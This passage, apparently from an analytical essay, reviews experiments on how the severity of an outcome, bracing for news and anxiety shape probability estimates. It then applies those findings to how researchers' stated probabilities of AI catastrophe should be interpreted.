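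The researchers asked other students why they had lowered a grade prediction as a professor returned exams. Of the 96 who gave usable answers, 37% said they wanted to avoid disappointment, another 26% mentioned anxiety or insecurity, and 11% mentioned new information.

### Does a low expectation soften the blow?

Golub, Gilbert and Wilson (2009), in *Anticipating One's Troubles*, argue that expecting the worst does more harm than good. In their first two experiments, Harvard students took a personality test and waited to hear whether they were the best, middle or worst of three types. During the wait, a computer told some students that they had a 91% chance of being the best type and others that they had a 91% chance of being the worst. Everyone in Study 1a then learned that they were the worst type, and everyone in Study 1b that they were the best. Students rated their feelings five minutes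 before the news and two minutes after it. The scores run from −12, for extreme disappointment and no happiness, to 12.

| Study and news | Waiting, expected good news | Waiting, expected bad news | Afterwards, expected good news | Afterwards, expected bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, bad news | 6.0 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 1b, good news | 3.8 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 4.7 |

Students who expected bad news felt worse while they waited, but they did not feel significantly better afterwards. The researchers found the same pattern among students waiting for midterm grades. Those with low expectations felt worse three days before the results, but expectations were unrelated to mood a day after, once the researchers took the grades into account.

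These experiments were small, as Golub and colleagues acknowledge. In Study 1a, only 13 people expected bad news and 13 expected good news. Based on a calculation from the averages, the results are compatible with a cushioning effect of up to about 2.5 points. That would be a worthwhile benefit, but less than half of the 5.7-point harm from expecting bad news during the wait.

In *The costs of optimism and the benefits of pessimism* (2010), Sweeny and Shepperd found that students who had predicted higher exam scores felt worse after learning their results, even when the researchers accounted for actual scores. Immediately before the results, optimists felt no better than pessimists.

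Timing may explain part of the disagreement. If the benefit lasts about an hour, as the chemistry students' answers suggest, a survey the next day will miss it. Timing doesn't explain why Golub's team found no benefit two minutes after the news, but their experiments were too small to rule one out.

Even if bracing doesn't soften bad news, people may do it because they think it does. Golub and colleagues suggest that people who imagine bad news picture the moment they hear it and forget the hours that follow. Their results therefore cast more doubt on whether bracing makes people feel better than on whether it raises their estimates.

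### When anxiety favours hope

Anxiety also gives people a reason to think wishfully. Golub's students felt better when they expected good news, so someone with weeks to wait has a strong motive to believe that everything will be fine. In the model, people think wishfully whenever dread during the wait outweighs disappointment at the end. The worse the outcome, the more they gain from hope, so severity should lower their estimate of its probability.

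This makes the bracing account harder to test, because the account then fits whether severity raises or lowers an estimate. Researchers can avoid the problem by deciding in advance how near the news must be for people to brace. The students in the 1996 exam study were too optimistic at first and too pessimistic at the end, as the account predicts. But their early optimism may have come from plans to study hard in the weeks they had left, rather than from wishful thinking.

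### A changed belief or a pessimistic way of speaking

Carroll and colleagues think people usually believe their lowered predictions. In their example, a student's best guess at her score is 78, but she thinks anything from 70 to 83 is possible. As the results approach, she can move her guess down within that range without deceiving herself. But if she still thinks each score is as likely as before, she has changed only which score she chooses to report. That would be response bias, and it should do little to protect her from disappointment.

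Telling a researcher a lower number should not make a bad grade hurt less unless the student has also lowered her expectations. The brief emotional benefit among the chemistry students suggests that at least some of them believed their second prediction, although the conflicting analyses make this evidence weak. Students in the coffee experiment had little reason to fear looking foolish, because they believed that the experimenter was not allowed to see their scores. Those who blamed nothing on the coffee still gave lower predictions when they were about to get their results, which helps rule out that fear as the explanation.

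People also seem to separate being optimistic from giving a high probability. Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Do People Prescribe Optimism, Overoptimism, or Neither?*, asked 331 students to advise characters who were waiting to hear about an award, facing surgery or making an investment. Some students said how optimistic the character should be, and others said whether the character should overestimate or underestimate the chance of success. On scales from −2 to 2, where zero meant being accurate, students on average recommended being somewhat optimistic (0.37) but slightly underestimating the chance of success (−0.23).

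A person can give a pessimistic probability and still feel hopeful. If her disappointment depends on that hope, her pessimistic estimate will not protect her, even if she sincerely believes it. To test this, researchers would need to measure both the probability she gives and how hopeful she feels, shortly before the news and again after it.

A private bet could help show whether the student believes the number she states, but it is harder to use here than in the orchard. Winning money if she fails the exam would make failure less severe and reduce her need to brace for it. The payout would have to be small compared with what the exam means to her, but large enough for her to take the bet seriously.

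## Experiments that set the three accounts against each other

Loss adjustment, misattributed arousal and bracing can all produce the same raised estimate, but they differ about when a severe outcome should raise it.

| What changes | Loss adjustment | Misattributed arousal | Bracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can act on the estimate | Severity effect appears only then | No difference, unless people become more aroused | Smaller effect, because a distorted belief then does more harm |
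| The outcome is very good instead of very bad | No change for Harris, a higher estimate for Weber | Higher estimate | Lower estimate just before the news |
| News is about to arrive | No change, or a smaller effect | Larger effect if people grow more nervous | Effect appears or grows |
| The person estimating has something at stake | Not needed | Larger effect | Needed |
| The probability is less certain | Larger effect | No clear prediction | Larger effect, because people have more room to move |
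| Somebody else will use the estimate | Effect appears if a decision depends on it | No difference | No difference |

The experiments on the severity effect have not varied uncertainty, or changed who will use the estimate while keeping everything else the same, so the evidence concerns the first four rows.

### Controllability and the argument against fear

Harris argues that fear does not explain the severity effect, because in his experiments on control, severity had a clear effect only when somebody could still act. If readers of the orchard story overestimated the danger because picturing the poisoned girl frightened them, they should do so whether or not her father can put up a fence, since she faces the same danger either way. Harris adds that people typically feel fear when they have little control, so fear should raise estimates at least as much when the father can do nothing.

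The weak point is the assumption that the story without control is at least as frightening. Harris did not measure how frightened his participants were. Even if people who feel afraid tend to feel powerless, readers who learn that an imaginary farmer has run out of options might lose interest rather than become more afraid.

The version with control may also have made participants more tense, because the farmer asked for their help and the fence was a danger to the girl. If that version was more frightening, fear could explain the result as well as loss adjustment does.

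The air force story is a fairer comparison because the version without control, in which planes will fly over the town whatever anyone says, seems grimmer. But that study's evidence on control was inconclusive.

Even if all the premises hold, the argument rules out only fear of the outcome. An adviser can also fear getting the answer wrong. Weber's account includes this second fear, which should largely disappear when nobody can act on the estimate. So the experiments on control cannot show that loss adjustment works without emotion.

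Harris also considers surprise. Karl Teigen and Gideon Keren found that people reported more surprise at bad outcomes than at good ones when somebody could control what happened, and less when it was a matter of chance. If people think surprising outcomes are less likely, control should lower their estimates of bad outcomes, but Harris found that it raised them.

### Bodily signals and social power

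De Molière (2015), in *Interdependence of utility and probability estimates*, tested the arousal account against the loss-adjustment account more directly. If people treat bodily arousal as a sign of likelihood, the severity effect should depend on how well they sense their own bodily states (interoception).

In two experiments, the effect varied with how well people said they could sense their bodies, but not with an objective measure of that ability. Skin responses, which indicate arousal, also did not support the arousal account. Self-reported sensitivity may partly reflect anxiety, so the objective measures deserve more weight.

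Interoception could work in either direction, though. Someone who notices her racing heart has more arousal to misinterpret, but she may also be better at recognising where it came from. Vosgerau relied on the second possibility when he argued that having people rate their arousal stopped them from treating it as a sign of likelihood.

De Molière then tested whether social power changes the severity effect. Earlier research had suggested that powerful people are more aware of their bodies and feel more in control, so both accounts could predict a different severity effect in powerful people, but for different reasons. Across four studies, powerful people gave higher probabilities to negative events and powerless people did not. When de Molière varied whether the event was controllable, the results supported loss adjustment as the explanation.

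This is useful evidence because the story stays the same while people's sense of power varies, so its wording cannot explain a difference between powerful and powerless people. But power affects more than control. In three further experiments in the thesis, negative feelings made powerful people more avoidant than powerless people. If power makes people respond more strongly to anything negative, it might raise their estimates even when they don't consider how harmful an error would be. The controllability manipulation helps to rule this out, provided it did not also make participants feel more involved.

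De Molière also worked with Harris on the failed replications of Vosgerau's studies, so a test by researchers with no connection to either account would be valuable.

### What a gain does to an estimate

Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995), in *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, ran seven experiments to test whether desire for an outcome influences its estimated probability. In the first four, people saw a two-coloured grid or a jar of beads and estimated the chance of drawing one of the colours at random. Their estimates were no higher when that colour would bring a gain than when it would bring a loss.

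Two more experiments used stories about rivals, such as parents fighting over custody of a child. Details that made one rival more appealing did not make readers think that rival was more likely to win. Promising readers a prize if that rival won had a slight effect. In the last experiment, some people would win a prize if the Dow Jones share index moved by more than 20 points in a week, and others would win if it didn't. The two groups gave similar probabilities of a move that large.

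These results are better evidence against wishful thinking than against misattributed arousal. If excitement makes both gains and losses seem more likely, comparing the two may show no difference. Harris similarly objects that Bar-Hillel and Budescu treated desirability as a single scale from very bad to very good, so effects at the two ends could cancel out. He points out that when the outcome affected participants personally, their average estimate was higher for a large loss than for a small one.

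Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, calculated effect sizes for three of the four drawing experiments. In two of them, estimates were higher for losses than for gains, by 0.45 and 0.63 standard deviations. This resembles a severity effect, and Harris's account does not easily explain it because nobody in the game had a decision to make. But the same difference would appear if people lowered their estimates of gains, as bracing predicts.

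Harris thought money might be too dull a reward to influence estimates, so he ran four experiments with outcomes meant to stir more feeling. In Study 8, a Rolex employee picked a box that might contain a prize. In Studies 9 and 10, scientists searched one part of a rainforest for a medicinal plant. In Study 11, participants themselves drew a straw from a tin of birdseed, and those who could win a Mars bar had it in front of them.

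| Study | Better outcome | Plainer outcome | People analysed | Size of average gap | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | watch worth £9,820 | paperweight worth £9.99 | 99 | under 1 point | 0.28 |
| 9 | possible cure for cancer | possible cure for cold sores | 88 | about 3 points, lower for cancer | 1.05 |
| 10 | as in Study 9 | as in Study 9 | 100 | under 1 point | 0.02 |
| 11 | Mars bar | no prize | 100 | about 1.5 points | 0.29 |

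None of the differences was significant. The gaps are calculated from Harris's statistics. Those statistics also suggest that no single study had much more than a 50% chance of detecting a true gap of three points. Together, the four studies had about an 85% chance, so they would probably have detected an effect as large as the one in the later orchard studies.

Harris also pooled Studies 8 to 10 to compare the hypothesis of no effect with that of some effect. The results were between three and eight times as likely if there was no effect, depending on the grid. When he assumed smaller effects, the data never favoured any of them more than slightly.

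This counts against the arousal account only if the outcomes excited people. In a pilot test, people rated a cancer cure as more desirable than a cure for cold sores, but people can find an outcome desirable without being excited by it. An employee's lucky dip may not excite anyone else.

### Does a missed opportunity count as a loss?

Harris's four experiments can't settle his dispute with Weber over whether loss adjustment applies to good outcomes, because nobody in them could act on the estimate. The employee was going to pick a box anyway, the scientists were already searching their site, and the participant would draw a straw whatever she wrote down. Nobody would have missed an opportunity by guessing too low, so Weber's account doesn't clearly predict an effect either. A fair comparison of good and bad outcomes would need a decision that depends on the estimate in both cases.

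Harris describes a possible experiment in which the leader of the scientists asks for an estimate before deciding whether to make the expedition. People might then give a higher figure because they think even a small chance of curing cancer is worth pursuing.

That example also shows a problem with Harris's view that missing a good outcome has no negative consequences. If the leader cancels the expedition because the estimate is too low, people the plant would have saved may die. Their deaths are a negative consequence, so Harris's version should predict a higher estimate here. Whether a cure is a gain or the prevention of a loss depends on how the experimenter describes it.

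Krizan and Windschitl's review can't resolve the disagreement because it covers only outcomes that people could not control. They had good reason to exclude the others, since wanting an outcome you can influence can make a higher expectation reasonable. For example, a runner who badly wants to win may train harder.

Within that limit, they found 17 reports of experiments that varied how desirable an outcome was. When people guessed what would happen in a game of chance, the odds of predicting an outcome were about 2.3 times as high if it was desirable. When people judged how likely an outcome was, the average difference was only 0.01 standard deviations, across nine samples with 286 people. For more realistic events, such as contests between two people, the average difference was 0.20 standard deviations, conventionally a small effect. That figure omits two experiments that found no significant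 effect, because their reports lacked the detail needed to include them.

Effects in opposite directions can average out to near zero, and the nine samples differed by more than chance would explain. In their own experiment, Krizan and Windschitl paid people if a teammate won a trivia contest. People were too hopeful about the teammate's chances in easy categories, such as fast food chains, and too pessimistic in hard ones, such as baroque music. They may have thought about how much the teammate knew and forgotten that the opponent would face the same questions.

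Newer studies have made the influence of desire more credible. *Not by desire alone* cites experiments that found this influence when researchers randomly assigned which outcome people wanted, and when they offered $50 for accuracy. But desire should make bad outcomes seem less likely, so it works against the severity effect.

### Imminent news and personal stakes

In the study of the invented TAA deficiency, severity raised estimates only among people who expected to be tested, which is hard to explain by loss adjustment. Someone who will soon get a test result needs her own estimate less, because she can use the result to decide whether to seek treatment. If people were guarding against a harmful underestimate, those who did not expect to be tested had more reason to give a high estimate.

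Bracing explains the result easily. Harris attributes it instead to a wish not to "jinx" the outcome, which could affect the report alone.

But bracing can't explain the orchard experiments, where participants had nothing at stake. Misattributed arousal could apply to both situations, but it also predicts that a personal threat should make danger seem more likely. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues found something closer to the opposite. Across four experiments, 1,116 people had to identify patterns, and they were less likely to be correct when the pattern could lead to an electric shock or a loss of money.

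The bracing account doesn't predict this either, unless the comfort of hoping during the wait outweighs the disappointment afterwards. But the task measured how well people recognised a pattern, and someone might miss a warning sign and still overestimate the danger when asked for a number.

### Whether the accounts can be combined

Loss adjustment and bracing could both be right in different situations. A farmer's adviser may raise her estimate because a child's safety depends on it, while a patient may raise hers the night before a diagnosis because she dreads being disappointed. The coffee experiment suggests that arousal may contribute to bracing, even if it doesn't raise estimates in the way Vosgerau proposed.

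The two processes could also oppose each other. Suppose a woman will wait six months for the result of a genetic test and can book extra screening in the meantime. Loss adjustment should raise her estimate of the risk, because underestimating it might lead her to skip the screening. But she also has a motive to believe the risk is low, because that would spare her six months of dread. An experimenter who found no severity effect in people like her could not tell whether the two processes had cancelled out or neither was at work.

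Harris suggests another explanation for some of the same results, which is that participants who wanted the farmer to protect his daughter may have exaggerated the danger to persuade him. He regards this as consistent with loss adjustment, which is true if the term includes changes to the reported probability. But it conflicts with his view that people's internal estimates change, because someone can exaggerate without believing the higher figure.

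Attention is another possible explanation. Harris uses it in *Understanding the coherence of the severity effect and optimism phenomena* (2017) to reconcile the severity effect with the common claim that people are optimists. But a diamond watch did not raise estimates as poison did, which it should have if good outcomes attract attention as bad ones do.

Bilgin suggested in 2012 that vivid outcomes may seem more likely because they are easier to imagine. According to Krizan and Windschitl, this could happen because people who imagine an event also imagine what might cause it, and those causes then come to mind more easily than the causes of other outcomes. Anxious people may imagine bad outcomes out of habit, and others may do so to prepare themselves.

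This could explain why severity raised estimates in the dice and container stories, where the text gave nobody a way to act. It explains the orchard result less well, because a poisoned child is just as easy to picture when her father can't put up a fence. Perhaps being asked about the fence makes people imagine what will happen without one. An experimenter could test this by asking some participants to picture the girl eating a bad apple before they give their estimates. If imagination is responsible, picturing this should raise their estimates even when her father can do nothing.

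## What each account implies for stated probabilities of AI catastrophe

In the orchard experiments, people who saw the same grid had the same evidence and answered the same question, but people who state a probability of AI catastrophe, often called p(doom), have read different evidence and often mean different events. Some answer surveys that publish only group results, while others speak under their own names because they want to change what governments and companies do.

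### Who gave the figures, and for what purpose

In the best-known survey, from 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers. One question was about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some people gave very high figures. Grace's group repeated the survey in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

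More recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about world events. In May and June 2026, its organisers asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 2% chance of this by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. For a catastrophe by 2030, the figures were 0.08% and 1%.

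LEAP's intended readers include policymakers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts receive about $167 per survey and can win prizes for accuracy. Grace's survey paid people the same amount regardless of accuracy.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts anonymously in late 2025 to help governments and companies set priorities. The experts answered in three rounds and saw one another's reasons between rounds. On average, they put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% over five years if nobody took new precautions. But "catastrophe" in the survey could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, far short of extinction.

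People who speak publicly tend to give higher figures. In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger of AI, his colleague Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, wrote that AI could kill all humans. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quotes his estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." She then restates it as a chance of destruction by 2030, which is about four years away instead of ten.

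*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The safety researcher Paul Christiano gave no number, but Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

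*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of something going badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. In *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), individual estimates range from under 0.01%, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

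| Who answered | Event | Published under their names | Reward for accuracy | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | No | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity, by 2100 | No | Prizes, but 2100 is too late for most | Median 2% or 10%, depending on AI progress |
| Experts questioned by Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion in damage or similar, in five years | No | Possible after 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
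| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans, in ten years | Yes | None | Above 10% |
| Dario Amodei | Disaster on the scale of civilisation | Yes | None | 10–25% |

Nobody can reward a correct forecast of human extinction after the event. For questions whose answers can't be checked, LEAP's organisers are considering rewarding forecasters based on how their answers compare with other people's. But if the severity of an outcome has raised everyone's stated probability, comparing their answers won't reveal the increase.

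Forecasting websites such as Metaculus have the same difficulty with extinction, although they can score their users on other questions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that Metaculus users put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% in March 2026, with AI accounting for about three percentage points.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers 241 language models gave to Grace's question. These answers are little help in checking human figures for bias, because language models learn from text that people have written. If severity raises the probabilities people publish, it may raise the models' answers too.

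### What a stated 23% could mean

Suppose a safety researcher states a 23% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century. If she used the quantile rule to adjust this figure for the consequences of error, her average belief depends on whether she is more worried about overestimating or underestimating the risk, and on how unsure she is. The table gives the average belief that would lead her to say 23% in each case. The very unsure researcher's belief is as spread out as the Beta(1,9) distribution used earlier, and the fairly sure researcher's is about as narrow as Beta(100,900).

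| How sure she is | Guessing too low is 9 times as costly | Both errors equally costly | Guessing too high is 9 times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unsure | 10% | 25% | 42% |
| Fairly sure | 21% | 23% | 25% |

The first row is probably more realistic for extinction, because nobody has a large set of similar cases to learn from. A listener who knows only that she said 23% therefore can't tell whether her average belief is 10% or 42%. Knowing how wide her uncertainty is would help, but published surveys rarely show this. LEAP's forecasters give a range for quantities such as electricity use, but only a single probability for yes-or-no events.

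A loss-adjusted figure can also mislead policymakers who use it. *The Economics of p(doom)* asks how high a risk of extinction a benevolent planner should accept in return for faster economic growth. That limit already accounts for how bad extinction would be. Suppose the limit were 15% and the researcher believed 10% on average but said 23% to be safe. A planner who compared 23% with 15% would count severity twice and reject a risk that is acceptable by the planner's own standard.

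If arousal explains the figure, the researcher sincerely believes 23%, and a listener can't correct it by considering her motives for speaking. In Vosgerau's experiments, having a stake at least doubled the odds people gave to bad outcomes, but other researchers could not reproduce the effect. There is therefore no good reason to halve her odds, which would lower 23% to 13%.

The arousal account predicts that she will also overestimate the chance of an extremely good outcome, such as AI ending most disease, if that prospect excites her. If asked on another occasion for the chance that humanity survives, she may give more than 77%. Her figures should be highest when she is most agitated, perhaps in the week a colleague resigns. Someone who has worked on the problem for ten years may be less agitated by it than a student who has just heard about it, so the account doesn't imply that the people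 most involved in AI safety have the most distorted beliefs.

Bracing is a poor explanation for high stated probabilities of human extinction, because nobody would be left to feel disappointed. In the earlier model of bracing, pessimism could still benefit people, but only by making survival a pleasant surprise.

However, she would have to wait decades to learn that humanity had survived to 2100, and she has to live with her dread until then. With the invented values used earlier, that dread outweighs the pleasant surprise after about three days. Over decades, the model therefore predicts that she would lean towards hope and state a lower probability of catastrophe than the evidence supports.

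She might still brace for nearer events, such as the results of a test for dangerous capabilities. If so, her stated probability might rise as the test approached, even though she had learned nothing new about the system, and fall back after a reassuring result. But she would be bracing for a failed test, and it isn't clear that this would change her stated probability of extinction by 2100.

### When a high figure is the more costly mistake

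Colleagues may think less of a researcher who puts the probability of extinction at 40%, and a chief executive who says the same may alarm investors. Anyone who worries more about these reactions than about underestimating the danger has a reason to state a lower probability. Under the quantile rule, this could lead a very unsure researcher whose estimate is 10% to state 1%.

The reputational penalty for misjudging extinction risk is also lopsided. A forecaster who overestimates the risk can expect people to bring it up every year that humanity survives, but if humanity dies out, nobody will be left to criticize one who underestimated it. A forecaster who mainly wants to protect her reputation therefore has reason to report a probability below her private estimate, and one who mainly wants to prevent the disaster has reason to report one above it, even if they have read the same evidence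 and privately agree.

Payments for accuracy can push figures down as well. Take the squared penalty described earlier, for a forecaster who believes p and states r. After a catastrophe, money would be worth only a fraction k of what it is worth to her otherwise, perhaps because she might be dead. Her expected penalty, in terms of what money is worth to her, is

kp(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

which is smallest when

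r = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

If money would be worth half as much after the catastrophe, a forecaster who is paid for accuracy and believes the probability is 10% does best by reporting about 5%. If money would be worth nothing, as with extinction, she does best by reporting 0% whatever she believes. So a payment that would encourage honest forecasts about an orchard gives forecasters a reason to understate the risk of extinction. The incentive is weak for small prizes, and a conscientious forecaster would probably ignore it.

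Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop modern AI, said in 2024 that he personally thought the existential risk was above 50%, but gave a figure of 10–20% to account for the opinions of other people, who thought it was lower. His stated probability was therefore lower than his own estimate, though not necessarily because of embarrassment. Moving towards the views of other informed people is reasonable, and if Hinton fully accepted their views as evidence, the lower figure would be his considered belief.

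The evidence about people inside AI companies is mostly anecdotal. In a partisan newsletter article, *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy*, Winnerman (2026) reports that Coxon gave up his stock options when he left Anthropic, and describes Coxon's warning as something AI developers tell each other at dinner. If that description is right, many insiders are more worried than their public statements suggest. Giving up the options is a reason to think Coxon was sincere, although he could still have overestimated the danger.

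But commercial pressure can also favour high figures. *The Economics of p(doom)* points out that leaders of AI companies have mentioned risks of about 10–25% while continuing to develop the technology. A frightening probability might make a company's products seem more powerful or its safety work more necessary. Shendruk thinks such figures lend authority to a wild claim and distract people from what is really going on. A chief executive may have reason to sound worried to legislators and calm to investors, so it is hard to know in general whether executives adjust their figures up or down.

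Deflation can also change the belief itself. Someone who has spent her career building AI will find life easier if she believes it is safe. In Mayraz's model, an optimist as strongly affected by payoffs as the pessimist in the earlier flood example would believe 4% when the evidence supports 10%. If this optimist said 23%, the evidence would support about 44%, and a private bet would not reveal the distortion.

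Critics of high figures sometimes overlook this possibility. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) jokes that people who find it vexing to keep so many considerations in their heads can just make up a number. If that is a good objection, it applies equally to Hubinger's 10% and LeCun's 0.01%.

### What the existing data can test

None of the surveys and panels described here tests the three accounts directly, but some of the existing data allow rougher checks.

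One test is to compare what people say in public with what they say in a survey that doesn't publish their names. People who exaggerate to persuade others should give higher figures in public, while those who fear embarrassment should give lower ones. The comparison has to use the same people in both settings, because those who are most worried are more likely to speak out. LEAP's organisers could try this, since they know who answered and their panel includes 12 people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI. With so few people, though, only a large difference would show up.

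The organisers have already run a related check. Of the experts who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues gave these respondents less weight, and the overall results hardly changed. But that analysis covered only the first three surveys, which were about AI progress, scientific discovery and the adoption of AI. The same reweighting might change the 2026 catastrophe forecasts more. Even that would not prove bias, because people in the movement may have read more of the arguments about AI risk.

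The effect of controllability is harder to check. Harris's version of loss adjustment predicts that people will give higher figures if they think somebody can still prevent the disaster. But those people may also expect somebody to succeed, which would lower their figures. So researchers need to ask people how likely the disaster is if nobody takes further precautions.

Saeri and colleagues did something close to this by asking experts about two futures. Assuming no new precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Assuming practical precautions, only five risks stayed above 10%. The drop shows only that the experts expected precautions to work. But the data are public, so someone could compare the no-new-precautions answers of experts who thought precautions would help a lot with those of experts who thought they would help little.

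That comparison could mislead, because high initial estimates and large drops would go together even without a severity effect. Only an estimate that starts at 20% or higher can fall by 20 points. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking separately how preventable each risk is.

Researchers could reanalyze Grace's survey to check whether arousal raises the stated probabilities of good outcomes as well as bad ones. In one question, quoted on the Manifold prediction market page *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, respondents had to assume that human-level AI would exist and divide 100% between five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. If arousal makes both extremes seem likely, the most emotionally involved respondents should give more to the two extremes and less to the middle.

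Someone who calmly thinks AI will be very powerful should give the same pattern of answers. The five probabilities also have to add up to 100%, so people can't raise one without lowering another. A new survey could avoid this constraint by splitting its participants, as Vosgerau did, and asking one group about extremely good outcomes and the other about extremely bad ones.

LEAP asked about benefits a month after it asked about catastrophes, but most of the questions were about quantities rather than probabilities. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected 500,000 deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with 1.65 million if it is slow. The same experts thought people's satisfaction with their lives would barely change.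 One of the few probabilities was a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies would be growing by at least 10% a year in 2050 if progress is rapid. That is hard to compare with a 10% chance of catastrophe, because economists would have reasons to doubt such growth that don't depend on how exciting they found it.

Milder and more severe AI risks are hard to compare for the same reason that skin cancer and stomach trouble were. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) found that experts and American voters rated existential risks as more harmful but less likely than other AI risks. This doesn't count against a severity effect, which could have made a very unlikely event seem only fairly unlikely.

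The voters also rated existential risks as more likely than the experts did. In LEAP, the order was reversed for a much smaller harm. Members of the public gave a 35% chance of AI killing at least 50 people or causing $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, while the median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. This pattern would be expected if severity affects the public's estimates more than experts'. But the two studies had different participants and took place in different years, and experts may know more about how AI could cause a moderate disaster.

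The way researchers ask the question can also change answers far more than any severity effect in the orchard did. In work connected with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, an earlier forecasting contest, the public's median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million when the phrasing changed. Any check that compares groups or events therefore has to use the same answer format throughout.

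Bracing could show up in repeated forecasts. LEAP plans to repeat some of its questions, but only about once a year, too rarely to catch a change in the days before news. A forecasting site that records estimates daily would be more useful. If estimates of AI risk regularly rose just before important test results and fell afterwards, even when the results were no better than expected, new information could not easily explain the pattern.

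In the Harvard study *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience's median answer rose from about 50% before the event to about 70% after it. This rise can't distinguish between the accounts, because people may have heard persuasive arguments, become more frightened or noticed that others in the room were worried.

### Why not subtract a fixed amount?

A reader who suspects a severity effect might want to lower every high estimate. The later orchard studies found an effect of about three percentage points. Subtracting three points turns 23% into 20%, but it also turns 1% into −2%. The reader could adjust the odds instead. A rise from 50% to 53% multiplies the odds by about 1.13, and dividing the odds by that factor turns 23% into 21% and 1% into 0.9%. The experiments don't show which correction is right for small probabilities, and they measured the effect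 in people reading hypothetical scenarios about apples. Nobody has measured it in professionals who forecast AI risk. The nearest evidence is the weather study, in which the effect varied between countries.

A fixed discount would also lower the figures of people who had not exaggerated, including anyone who had already lowered her figure to avoid embarrassment. And if speakers know that listeners will discount their figures, they have a reason to state higher ones. Patt and Schrag similarly thought that audiences expect exaggeration about disasters.

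*Dark Speculation* (2025) suggests a more promising approach, in which one group writes stories about how a catastrophe might happen and another, such as insurance underwriters, estimates its probability and cost. The underwriters record the two estimates separately, which makes it easier to see whether anyone has counted severity twice. However, the paper's argument that this would curb exaggeration assumes that the underwriters' errors get smaller as the calamity gets bigger, which the severity effect gives some reason to doubt. Underwriters also have their own reason to raise the probability, because they lose more money by setting a premium far too low than by setting it slightly too high.

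Large disagreements about AI risk probably have causes other than severity. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people with opposing views tried to understand why they disagreed. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. The odds differ by a factor of about 200. In the first orchard study, the severity effect was about five percentage points, which changes the odds by a factor of only about 1.2 at a probability of 50%. Both groups were also judging the same outcome, so severity could explain the gap only if it affected one group far more than the other.

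They could instead have different models of how the world works. Participants spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project and could summarise the other side's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation. In LEAP, the median expert's estimate for 2100 was five times as high when the question assumed rapid AI progress as when it assumed slow progress. Two groups that disagreed only about the speed of progress could therefore give very different answers without either being biased.

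Experts may also differ in what they know. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had limited exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. People who know those ideas may have better evidence for their estimates. But people who are already worried are more likely to study AI safety, so a link between knowledge and worry doesn't show which came first.

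Stated probabilities can depend as much on who chooses to answer as on what those people know. Before the Harvard event, the audience's average estimate was 50.5%, about three times the AI researchers' average in 2023. People who attend an evening about AI and extinction are likely to be worried already. The organisers had also added a note about "unimpeded" development to the question and asked people to choose from ranges instead of writing a number. AI had advanced a great deal in the two years between the surveys, so some of the difference may be a response to new evidence.
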